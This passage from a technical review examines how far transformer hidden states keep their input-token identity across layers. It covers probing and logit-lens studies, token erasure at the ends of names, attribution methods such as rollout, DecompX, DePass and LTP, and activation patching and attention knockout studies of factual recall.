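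Results differ widely between tokens, which the average does not show. Lys and colleagues print the readouts for a passage containing the words "musical chord into the intensities of its". At the first word, the lens returned "musical" through layer 20 and then switched to "instrument", a plausible but wrong guess at the next word. At "into", it alternated between "into" and the BOS token in layers 0 to 6 and returned neither after that. These two positions in the same sentence stopped matching their input tokens more than ten layers apart, so there is no single layer at which persistence ends for a whole text.

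Tokens may be unreadable in the middle layers because they have faded or because the model has re-encoded them. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a separate linear map for every layer of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The design resembles that of Brunner and colleagues, except that the decoder chose from the entire vocabulary. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network. It partly recovered in later layers, then dropped again near the output.

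The recovery is informative because of the causal mask. Earlier positions never receive the token at position $i$, so they cannot send it back there. Apart from what a decoder could guess from the preceding words, whatever a late layer reveals about the token must have been in that position's vector at every layer before it. At least some of the dip in the middle therefore reflects information that was present but not linearly readable. (The argument does not apply to one of the embedding models in the study, which has no causal mask.)

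Lys and colleagues suspected that leftover information about the input token interferes with prediction. To test this, they weakened the residual connection at chosen layers:

$$x_{l+1} = \alpha\, x_l + F_l\left(\text{LN}(x_l)\right).$$

$F_l$ stands for everything the layer computes, LN for layer normalisation, and $\alpha$ for the fraction of the old vector that is kept. An ordinary transformer has $\alpha = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ made training worse, so they kept it above zero. They trained 12-layer models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and compared fixed cuts with a learned gate that determined where to weaken the connection. The gate came to weaken it at the last layer, and the model with the gate did better than the unmodified one by 0.3 to 0.8 points on four text collections.

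These gains are small, and all come from small models. The fixed cuts also fit the explanation poorly, because weakening the first layer helped most, while the explanation implies that the input token should do the most harm in late layers, where the model is already forming its prediction. The TIDE architecture makes nearly the opposite change by supplying the token again at later layers, so it is far from settled that models benefit from discarding the input token.

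### Token erasure at the ends of words and names

For some tokens the loss comes much earlier. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the token at or near a position from that position's hidden state. Offset 0 is the token at that position, and offset −1 is the one before it. They trained a probe for each offset from −3 to +1 at each of the 32 layers, using 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of mixed text. Each probe chose from the full vocabulary. On new text from the Pile, accuracy for current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rose.

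They then tested the probes on CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", using only the prompts that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b). At the last token of the subject, accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens collapsed within the first layers. No other positions showed a comparable drop, and accuracy at the subject's first and middle tokens declined only mildly. In a name like "Star Wars", the probes soon fail to recover either "Wars" or "Star" from the vector at "Wars", though they can still recover "Star" from the vector at its own position.

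Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure. They also found it at the ends of multi-token words and names in Wikipedia articles. When a subject was a single token, the probes still recovered the preceding token nearly 100% of the time. The loss seems to happen when the model combines several tokens into one unit, and being a name is not enough to cause it.

Their explanation is that the model has an implicit vocabulary of words, names and phrases in addition to the tokenizer's list. On this view, early layers combine the four fragments of "northeastern", retrieve an entry for the word and write it at the last fragment, where spelling details are no longer needed. This fits separate evidence that models gather facts about a name at its last token. Position 4 of the Space Needle sentence is the last token of a name, so "le" is probably among the first labels in that sentence to become misleading.

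To look for such units automatically, they defined an erasure score for a sequence of $n$ tokens running from position $p$ to position $q$. Let $\delta(t, i)$ be the probability that the layer-1 probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token at offset $i$, minus the probability that the layer-9 probe gives to it. The score is

$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + S_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}.$$

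$S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ both sum $\delta(t,i)$ over the positions $t$ of the sequence and the offsets $i = -1$ and $i = -2$. $S_{\text{in}}$ includes the terms where the token at $t+i$ lies inside the sequence, and $S_{\text{out}}$ includes those where it lies before the sequence. A sequence scores highly if its last token becomes unreadable at its own position and if, at the sequence's positions, preceding tokens inside the sequence become unreadable while those before it stay readable.

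An algorithm then split each document into the segments with the highest scores. The best segments in a passage about Thelonious Monk included "dramatic", "twists" and "silences", all of which the tokenizer splits into several tokens. But the score was a weak detector of words and names. Of the sequences it found for Llama-2-7b in 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, and these made up fewer than 2% of the multi-token words and names in the articles. One of the highest-scoring sequences for this model was a row of 72 equals signs. For Llama-3-8b, which has a larger token vocabulary, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names, although many others were sensible phrases such as "gold medalists". Erasure is clear on average, but its absence at a given position is weak evidence that the model has not formed a unit there.

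### Whether the token is gone or harder to read

A probe can fail because its training data contained few examples of the tokens it has to name. Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this explanation for Llama-2-7b. One is that the first and middle tokens of names should also have become unreadable if it were correct, and they did not. The other is that the token sequences inside names were about as rare in the probes' training text as the other test sequences, and the effect remained after the researchers removed the few that occurred often.

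Neither check rules out a change of encoding. The probes learned from a random mix of positions, most of which were not the last token of a name. If the model stores "le" in one set of directions at ordinary positions and in another at the ends of names, a probe trained on the mix would learn mainly the ordinary encoding and fail on the rest. Brunner and colleagues saw a similar failure across layers, when the map from layer 1 missed tokens that another map could find. A probe trained only on the last tokens of names would test whether the encoding changes there. A non-linear probe would also help, because the injectivity theorem implies that the vectors still determine the whole prefix, though the form may be very hard to decode.

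The ordinary probe is still the right test for some purposes. An attention head uses the same key and value matrices at every position. If it copies token identities using the directions that work at most positions, it will fail to copy the last token of a name, just as the probe fails to read it, even if the information is still there. Other heads could use a special encoding. The erasure study shows that the last token of a name stops being readable in the usual way within a few layers, but not that the token has been destroyed.

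The evidence also covers only two models from one family, English text, and names the models knew. Feucht and colleagues leave open what happens with invented towns or people who are not famous. If erasure depends on retrieving a stored entry, fragments of an unfamiliar name should stay readable through more layers.

### Tools that put a hidden state into words

When the input token no longer dominates a vector, some of what replaces it is information about other tokens. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes on the last-layer vector at a sentence's full stop, and the probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. A token that can be read at its own position can also be readable at other positions. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined a model that does its intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead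 of written steps. On an arithmetic task, a probe read the last input number with a confidence near 1 at the number's own position and about 0.85 at the answer position. The probe could also read the number at the position where the reasoning ended.

Probes can find only what researchers train them to detect. The logit lens is more open-ended, but its output is a ranking of single tokens, and no single token means "a tower in Seattle". When it returned "itself" or a piece of code such as "AnchorStyles" in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, the vector may have held definite information that the lens could not express.

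Newer tools produce sentences instead. Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and lets a language model continue from there. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer free-form questions about hidden states, which can come from several positions and layers at once. As part of its training, the model predicts the text around the position a state came from.

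That training task makes the answers hard to interpret. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this problem text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the vector and then answer from that text. This would be a positive result for recoverability, since the vector would have to contain enough to rebuild the words around it, but it would give little evidence about what else the model represents there. Bauer and colleagues therefore built training questions about the next part of a model's reasoning that were hard to answer from the text so far. Their full set of changes raised the average score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still often invented details.

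The number of positions the oracle received also mattered. In one test, the original oracle had to explain why the model Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the final token's hidden state, and 2.10 when it received the hidden states of the last 50 tokens. Much of the relevant information was outside the final position, or at least was easier to read from other positions.

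Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models without needing questions with known answers. One writes a description of a single hidden state, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the vector. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation between hidden states.

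In one test of the method, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the vector at the newline after this line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. In another prompt, a line of code specified a reward for even numbers, and information about the reward was especially strong at the ">" that closed the line. Labelling these two vectors "newline" and "angle bracket" would have left out the rhyme and the reward.

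The description at the newline also mentioned a newline, so it still included the input token. But it gave the preceding word as "rabbit", when the line ends in "grab it". False details of this kind are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring positions were more often true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, so the tool is poorly suited to checking whether one particular token is still present. If a description doesn't mention a token, that is even less informative, because the model that writes the descriptions first learned from summaries of the text up to each position and may leave out trivial tokens.

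### Recoverability and causal use

Even a perfect decoder would not show whether the model uses the information it decodes. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, cite work by Gao and colleagues in which probes could locate the relevant information in a prompt, although the models did not use it in their answers.

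Information about tokens can also affect a model's vectors in layers where a probe has trouble finding it. Rizwan and colleagues compared sentences with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used similar words but meant something else. In the middle layers, where their probes were worst at naming tokens, a sentence's vector was especially likely to be closer to that of the sentence with similar words than to that of the paraphrase. However, the comparison used averages over all positions or the last position alone, so it cannot show that any particular vector kept its own token.

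Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the model uses the planned rhyme in the couplet by replacing the rabbit in the description with a mouse, along with related words such as "carrots". They turned the old and new descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to the hidden state at the newline only. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a word that fitted the new plan, usually "mouse" or "house". Later computation therefore uses the planned rhyme at that position. Testing whether it also uses the fact that the token there is a newline would require a different edit that changed the newline and left the rhyme alone.

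## Attribution studies: how much of each vector comes from its own token

A decoder can recover "le" from the vector at position 4 even if most of that vector depends on other tokens. Attribution methods try to measure how much each input token contributes to a hidden state, usually as a percentage. For a single layer of BERT-Base, estimates of a token's own average share range from 3% to 81% depending on the method, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

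### Sensitivity to the input token

Brunner and colleagues introduced Hidden Token Attribution, a gradient method that assigns each input token a share of a hidden state according to how strongly the state changes when that token changes slightly. On the 408 paraphrase examples from their decoding experiment, a token's median share of the vector at its own position in BERT was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the first three layers, every token was the largest contributor to its own vector. Some other token contributed more at 18% of positions by layer 6 and at 30% in the last two layers.

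The 10.7% share is about six times what an equal split would give each token (1.7%), since the examples averaged 58 tokens. Even in the last layers, the token at a position was usually the largest single source of its vector, although the other tokens together contributed far more. Among those other tokens, the closest neighbours contributed the most at every depth, while tokens more than ten positions away gained influence in the deeper layers. So in BERT, a vector's token label at least tends to indicate the right part of the sentence.

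### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed, needs only the attention weights. It averages them over heads and treats each average as the fraction of information that one position passes to another. It then multiplies the fractions along every path through the layers and adds up the paths. If $W^{(l)}$ holds the average weights in layer $l$, this amounts to a matrix product:

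$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}, \qquad A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I.$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection, which carries each vector forward at its own position. Abnar and Zuidema gave it half the weight as a simplifying assumption.

That assumption matters a great deal, even in a tiny example. Take "The Space Need", the first three tokens of the Space Needle sentence, in a two-layer model with a causal mask. Suppose each position attends equally to itself and to all earlier positions. Without and with the residual connection, the matrix for each layer is

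$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac34 & 0 \\ \tfrac16 & \tfrac16 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row of the squared matrix gives each token's share of the vector at position 3. With $W^2$, the shares are 61% for "The", 28% for "Space" and 11% for "Need". With $A^2$, they are 32%, 24% and 44%. Both calculations use the same attention weights, but the largest source changes from "The" to "Need".

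Earlier positions never receive "Need", so its only path to the final vector at position 3 stays at position 3, and its own-token share is $(1/3)^2$ or $(2/3)^2$. In a 32-layer model, at position 9 with uniform attention, the half-and-half rule keeps 5/9 of the token per layer, which leaves less than one part in a hundred million after the last layer. If each layer kept 95% instead, 19% would remain. The weight given to the residual connection therefore largely determines this share, even before the attention pattern is considered.

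Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout by replacing each input token with an "unknown" marker and measuring how much the probability of the right answer changed. In a six-layer model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, rollout's scores at the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, against 0.29 for raw attention. Rollout did much worse on a DistilBERT model that classified film reviews, where its correlation with gradient scores was 0.13, hardly better than the 0.09 for raw attention.

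Neither model had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that with one, rollout would favour early tokens, as it does for "The" above. *AtMan* (2023) reports that in a generative decoder, rollout instead produced large artifacts at the last two image patches of the input, possibly also because of the mask. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. Rollout also inherits the problems of attention weights, which are not unique in long texts and can be large at sink positions that supply little content. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix encodes and makes no claim about how hidden states evolve.

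### Measuring the residual connection

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, replaced the assumed half with a measurement. BERT's attention block adds the attention output to the incoming hidden state and then normalises the sum. At the scaling factor the model actually used, normalisation acts on each term of the sum separately, so one can split the block's output exactly into a vector from each source position plus a constant. Write $u_{i \leftarrow j}$ for the vector that position $j$ supplies to position $i$, and count the residual connection in $u_{i \leftarrow i}$. The context-mixing ratio compares the length of everything that came from elsewhere with the length of what stayed:

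$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} u_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert}{\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} u_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert + \lVert u_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}.$$

On 992 Wikipedia passages, the average ratio fell sharply as they counted more of the block.

| What the measure counts | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the attended vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
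| Attention weights, with half the total assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, including the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, including normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The mixing ratio fell because the residual connection carries much longer vectors than attention adds. In BERT-Base, the ratio averaged 18.8% and ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across positions. It was relatively high in the middle and later layers at positions holding BERT's mask token, where there is no word to preserve. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that low mixing suits BERT's training, in which the model must reproduce the input at most positions. They studied only masked models, so their ratios may not carry over to models that predict the next token.

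A little mixing in each layer can add up to strong mixing across the model. If each of 12 layers keeps 81.2% of what was at a position, about 8% of the original remains at the end. This crude calculation ignores the MLPs and any information that returns from other positions, but its result is close to the 10.7% from Hidden Token Attribution. Kobayashi and colleagues' conclusion that attention mixes less than people assumed is therefore compatible with Brunner and colleagues' finding of strong mixing across the whole model.

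### Why gradients and norms disagree

Accumulation over layers cannot explain the whole difference, because the own-token share under Hidden Token Attribution is already 30.6% after one layer. Part of the gap arises because the mixing ratio adds the vectors from other positions and then measures the length of the sum, while Hidden Token Attribution measures each token's effect separately and then adds the sizes. Suppose a token supplies a vector of length 7.5 to its own position, and 57 other tokens each supply one of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The sum of the 57 vectors has a length of about 7.5, which gives the token a share of 50%. Adding their lengths instead gives 57, which reduces the token's share to 12%.

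The methods also measure different things. A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change the output, whereas a norm measures the size of the input's current contribution. If a unit computes $\tanh(x)$ and a token supplies $x = 5$, the output is 0.9999 and comes entirely from that token. But the slope there is only 0.0002, so a gradient method gives the token almost no credit.

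Norm-based methods treat the attention weights as fixed, so they credit a token for the content that attention copies from its position but not for its influence on where attention goes. When an induction head copies a token, these methods credit the copied token, although the current token determined where the head attended. Gradients include this influence, since changing the current token changes the attention weights. The two approaches also covered different parts of the model, because Kobayashi and colleagues left out the MLPs.

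Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended the norm-based measure to the second residual connection and second normalisation in each BERT layer, then combined the layers with rollout. They left out the MLP's direct output because its non-linearity prevents an exact split. To check their scores, they compared them with gradient-times-input scores, which multiply each input by the gradient of the model's decision and so take some account of its size. Agreement depended heavily on which components they counted. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the average rank correlations were

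- −0.11 for attention weights alone, and −0.24 with the half-and-half residual rule
- 0.44 for vector norms, and 0.73 with the actual residual connection
- −0.21 after adding the first normalisation, and 0.77 after adding both.

The drop to −0.21 is odd, since that version covers more of the model than the one that scored 0.73. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations have unusually large or small learned weights in opposite directions. They suspect that these partly cancel, so including only one would distort the result. The last row of Kobayashi and colleagues' results includes only one. It barely changed their average mixing ratio, but a ranking of individual tokens based on it may be unreliable.

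High agreement with a gradient method is also limited evidence, since gradients have the weaknesses described above. Gradient methods are also slow. Even for single layers, a gradient-times-input version of Hidden Token Attribution took about two hours on 256 short texts, while all the other methods together took five seconds.

### Carrying one vector per input token

Rollout passes a single number from layer to layer, which loses information about direction. Suppose the vector at position 4 consists of two equally long parts, one from "Space" and one from "le", and a head in the next layer reads only directions in which the "Space" part lies. The head copies nothing from "le", but rollout passes on both tokens in equal shares. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping a whole vector for every input token:

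$$h_i^{(l)} = \sum_k h_{i \leftarrow k}^{(l)}.$$

Each part passes through the layer separately, with the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed at their observed values. DecompX replaces the MLP's activation function with a straight line through zero that gives the correct output at the observed input. The parts therefore still sum to the real hidden state. At the end, each part passes through the classifier, which gives each token's positive or negative contribution to the decision.

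Modarressi and colleagues tested attribution methods on BERT by masking the tokens that each method rated most important, so a better method should lower accuracy more. On SST-2, average accuracy fell to 40.8% with DecompX, compared with 57.7% for ALTI (the best rollout-based method) and 64.5% for Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one). When they kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX rated highest, accuracy fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%. A version that carried vectors between layers also outperformed an otherwise similar version that used rollout, which suggests that the information rollout loses matters in practice.

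DePass, from Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, applies the idea to generative models. At the start, the vector at position 4 has one non-zero component, the embedding of "le". As attention copies information into that position, the components for "The", "Space" and "Need" fill up as well. The attention weights and the activations of the MLP neurons stay at their observed values. For each neuron $k$, DePass divides the output at position $i$ among the input tokens $m$ using a softmax:

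$$\alpha_{i,m,k} = \frac{\exp\left(f_k \cdot h_{i \leftarrow m}\right)}{\sum_{m'} \exp\left(f_k \cdot h_{i \leftarrow m'}\right)}.$$

Here $f_k$ is the direction the neuron responds to, and $h_{i \leftarrow m}$ is token $m$'s component as it enters the MLP. The components always sum exactly to the hidden state, but many other rules would also produce components that do, so the exact sum doesn't show that each token got the right share. If one token contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes 0, DecompX's straight line gives the first token all of the output, while the softmax gives it 88%. If 57 tokens contribute 0 instead of one, the softmax gives the first token only 11%.

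In one experiment, Hong and colleagues compared tracing a vector to its sources with labelling it by position. They gave models a question along with false information, and trained a linear probe to detect untruthful hidden states. An earlier method, TACS, masks the tokens at the positions where the probe detects untruthfulness, which assumes that each vector represents the token that entered at that position. DePass traces the probe's score back to the input tokens and masks those that contributed most. Both methods masked the same number of tokens.

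For Llama-2-7b-chat on CounterFact, accuracy was 57.5% without the false information and 10.2% with it. TACS raised it to 25.7% and DePass to 43.1%. DePass did better than TACS for all six models on this dataset, and for four of the six on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. TACS did better there for both Qwen2 models, with 68.4% against 64.9% for the 7B version. Labelling vectors by position therefore often picked the wrong tokens to mask, but on some tasks it worked at least as well as tracing.

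### Faithfulness tests on a newer model

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, LTP, that works in the opposite direction, carrying the output vector of the correct next token back through the layers to each input embedding. Unlike DePass, LTP gives tokens credit for influencing where attention goes. Jantsch and colleagues compared it with earlier methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing the embeddings of selected tokens with zeros. The score below is the probability of the right answer when only the top-rated tokens remain, minus its probability when those tokens are missing, aggregated over different numbers of tokens. Higher scores are better.

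| Method | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD (reading) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

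Rollout did worse than a random ranking on factual prompts, and averaging attention from the last token beat rollout on all three datasets. DePass did much better than random on two of the datasets but much worse on the third, film reviews, where the evidence for a sentiment is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues attribute LTP's lead on the reviews to its handling of attention and gating. On factual prompts, their method worked best with 50–70% of the weight on the content being moved and the rest on the mechanisms that control its movement. This suggests that methods that treat attention as fixed miss something important, though the evidence comes from tuning a single method.

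Setting embeddings to zero also gives the model inputs unlike any it saw in training, which can distort the results. To address this, Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP's scores for 1,024 attention heads with the effects of activation patching. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads.

These tests all concern a model's output, so they don't establish whether a token's share of an intermediate vector is correct. A method could rank the inputs well for the answer "Seattle" but give poor percentages for the vector at position 4. The 10.7% for BERT is therefore still only a measurement of gradients, with no independent check.

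### Attribution across layers and between features

Some newer attribution methods do not divide a vector among input tokens at all. IG-Lens, from Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, stays at one position and asks at which layers the probability of a predicted token appears. It uses the logit lens to get a probability $f(h)$ for that token at each chosen layer, and credits each layer with the change since the previous chosen layer:

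$$\text{IG}_{L_j} = f(h_{L_j}) - f(h_{L_{j-1}}).$$

Nguyen derives the credits by integrating gradients along a straight line between the two hidden states, and they add up exactly to the total change from a baseline vector. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, nearly all the probability for "of" had arrived by layer 12. For "anoi", the second half of the city's name, 0.59 of the probability arrived at layer 16, the last layer.

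Attention has already mixed information from different tokens by the time IG-Lens starts. If layer 16 is credited with 0.59, the information it used could have come from "Vietnam", from "capital" or from the token at that position, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. It also ignores any effect a hidden state has through the layers above it. Nguyen proposes testing whether removing the credited layers harms the prediction more than removing others, but reports no results.

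Attribution graphs trace information between positions in more detail. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a network that approximates them using interpretable features, similar to those of an SAE. The graph's nodes are these features, each at a particular position and layer, plus the input embeddings, the output scores and error terms for what the replacement misses. Attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed at their values for the prompt, so the direct effect of one node on another is linear. An edge from a feature at position 4 to one at position 9 passes through the attention heads that connect them.

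Only the embedding nodes represent input tokens by definition. A feature at position 4 can represent the tower without implying anything about "le". Because the attention patterns are fixed, such a graph shows what a head moved from position 4 to position 9 but not why the head attended to position 4. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain the attention pattern itself in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into a sum of terms, one for each pair of features at the two positions. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes another extension, by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which adds a type of node for attention and runs on Qwen3-1.7B.

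### Origin and meaning

If DePass attributes 40% of the vector at position 4 to "le", that is evidence of where that part of the vector came from, given DePass's rules for dividing credit, but it doesn't establish what that part means. Suppose an MLP at position 4 recognises the full name and writes information about Seattle into the vector. DePass divides the MLP's output among the four tokens according to how strongly each one drove the neurons, so the share for "le" can go up even though the new information is about the city rather than the word fragment. A high own-token share is therefore compatible with the erasure that Feucht and colleagues found at the ends of names.

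A token can still be identified from its vector when it contributes only a small share of it. In BERT's last layer, another token contributed more than the position's own token at 30% of positions, but the linear decoder failed to identify only 7% of tokens. Brunner and colleagues found the same pattern at every layer where another token contributed more at any position.

Methods that keep whole vectors also let researchers examine what each component means, by decoding it separately. Hong and colleagues did this with directions instead of tokens. They split the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15 into a part that indicated the language of the text and a remainder, then carried both to the output. For a question about the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, the remainder favoured "Dutch" whether the prompt was in English, French or German, while the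 language part favoured words such as "the" or "nicht". Decoding the component from "le" in the same way would help show whether it still carries information about the fragment or now carries information about Seattle.

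## Intervention studies: tracing where information moves between positions

Attribution methods estimate where the content of a vector came from. To test whether later computation uses that content, researchers use activation patching and attention knockout, which blocks one position from attending to another. Experiments with both suggest that models often store useful information at positions whose tokens have little to do with it, such as the last fragment of a name, a comma or a line break.

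### Activation patching and attention knockout

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the same model. For the Space Needle sentence, they would be:

1. The clean run. The model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher saves its hidden states.
2. The corrupted run. The model processes a prompt with a different answer, for instance one that names a landmark in Rome in the same number of tokens.
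3. The patched run. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state, say the one at position 4 after layer 15, with the saved version. The later layers then run as usual.

If the patched run favours "Seattle", the state at position 4 carries information that can change the answer. A common measure uses the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. Let $D$ be the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is

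$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. Repeating the third run for every position and layer produces a map of where the information is. Many studies also patch in the opposite direction, from the second prompt into the first.

The choice of prompts determines what a result can show about persistence. Patching position 4 replaces the whole vector, including any trace of "le". But if both prompts have the same token at the patched position, such as a comma, any effect must come from something stored there other than the token's identity.

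Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout. To stop position 9 from reading position 4 in some layer, they set the attention score between them to minus infinity in every head, so that softmax gives the link a weight of zero:

$$s_{9,4} = -\infty \;\Rightarrow\; a_{9,4} = 0.$$

Geva and colleagues then measure how far the probability of "Seattle" falls. Patching locates the states that carry information, while knockout identifies the layers at which information moves directly from one position to another. Because the information may already have moved in an earlier layer, they block a window of several layers at once. Blocking the direct link still doesn't prevent information from moving indirectly, for example from "le" to "city" and then to "of".

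### How a model recalls a fact

Causal tracing, developed by Meng, Bau and colleagues, is a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject with noise instead of swapping it for another subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* applied it to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring only the layer 15 hidden state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the final position in the last layers also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

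The effect at the end of the subject came mainly from the MLPs. Restoring only their outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, restoring hidden states from the lowest layers no longer had an effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add facts about it.

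Geva and colleagues traced how these facts reach the final position, using about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words, which express the relation ("is in the city"), lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the final position receives information about the relation before it receives information about the subject. Nearly all of the subject information comes from the subject's last token. Blocking that token typically lowered the probability by 50–100%, while blocking only the rest of the subject usually left the prediction unchanged.

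Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to facts, because blocking attention to position 1 hurts the prediction whatever token is there, an effect related to attention sinks. When Geva and colleagues left position 1 unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%.

To see what the last subject position contained, the researchers applied the logit lens and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". Cancelling ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

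Attention then selects the relevant fact. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, there was at least one layer where the right answer was the top token in what attention added to the final position. At that point, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads did more than copy that vector's most prominent content.

In another experiment relevant to persistence, Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers old versions of some hidden states, saved from earlier in the same run. Using old states at the subject positions reduced successful extractions by up to half. The reduction was smaller at other positions, which suggests that the representations of words like "city" reach nearly their final useful form very early. However, extraction succeeded in only 5% of cases when the non-subject positions held raw embeddings, compared with 59% when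 they held states from after the first layer.

An input-token label may therefore still be a fair description of what later layers use from the relation words, but not of what they use from the last token of a name. Feucht and colleagues found that "le" would soon become hard to read at that position, and these interventions show that the model uses that position to supply facts about the tower.

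Other researchers have since found the same two sites in other models, though the components involved differ somewhat. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J. It also finds that the earliest attention layers have a strong effect at the last subject token, probably because they combine the tokens of the name. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention contributes more than the MLPs at that position in Qwen-based models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the two sites in four models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. Such models usually have no causal mask, so the mask may not be the only reason that factual information is concentrated at the end of a name.

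### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose where to edit a model's knowledge. Their editing method, ROME, alters one MLP's weights so that the vector at the last token of "Space Needle" retrieves a new answer, such as Paris. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where the tracing effect is large.

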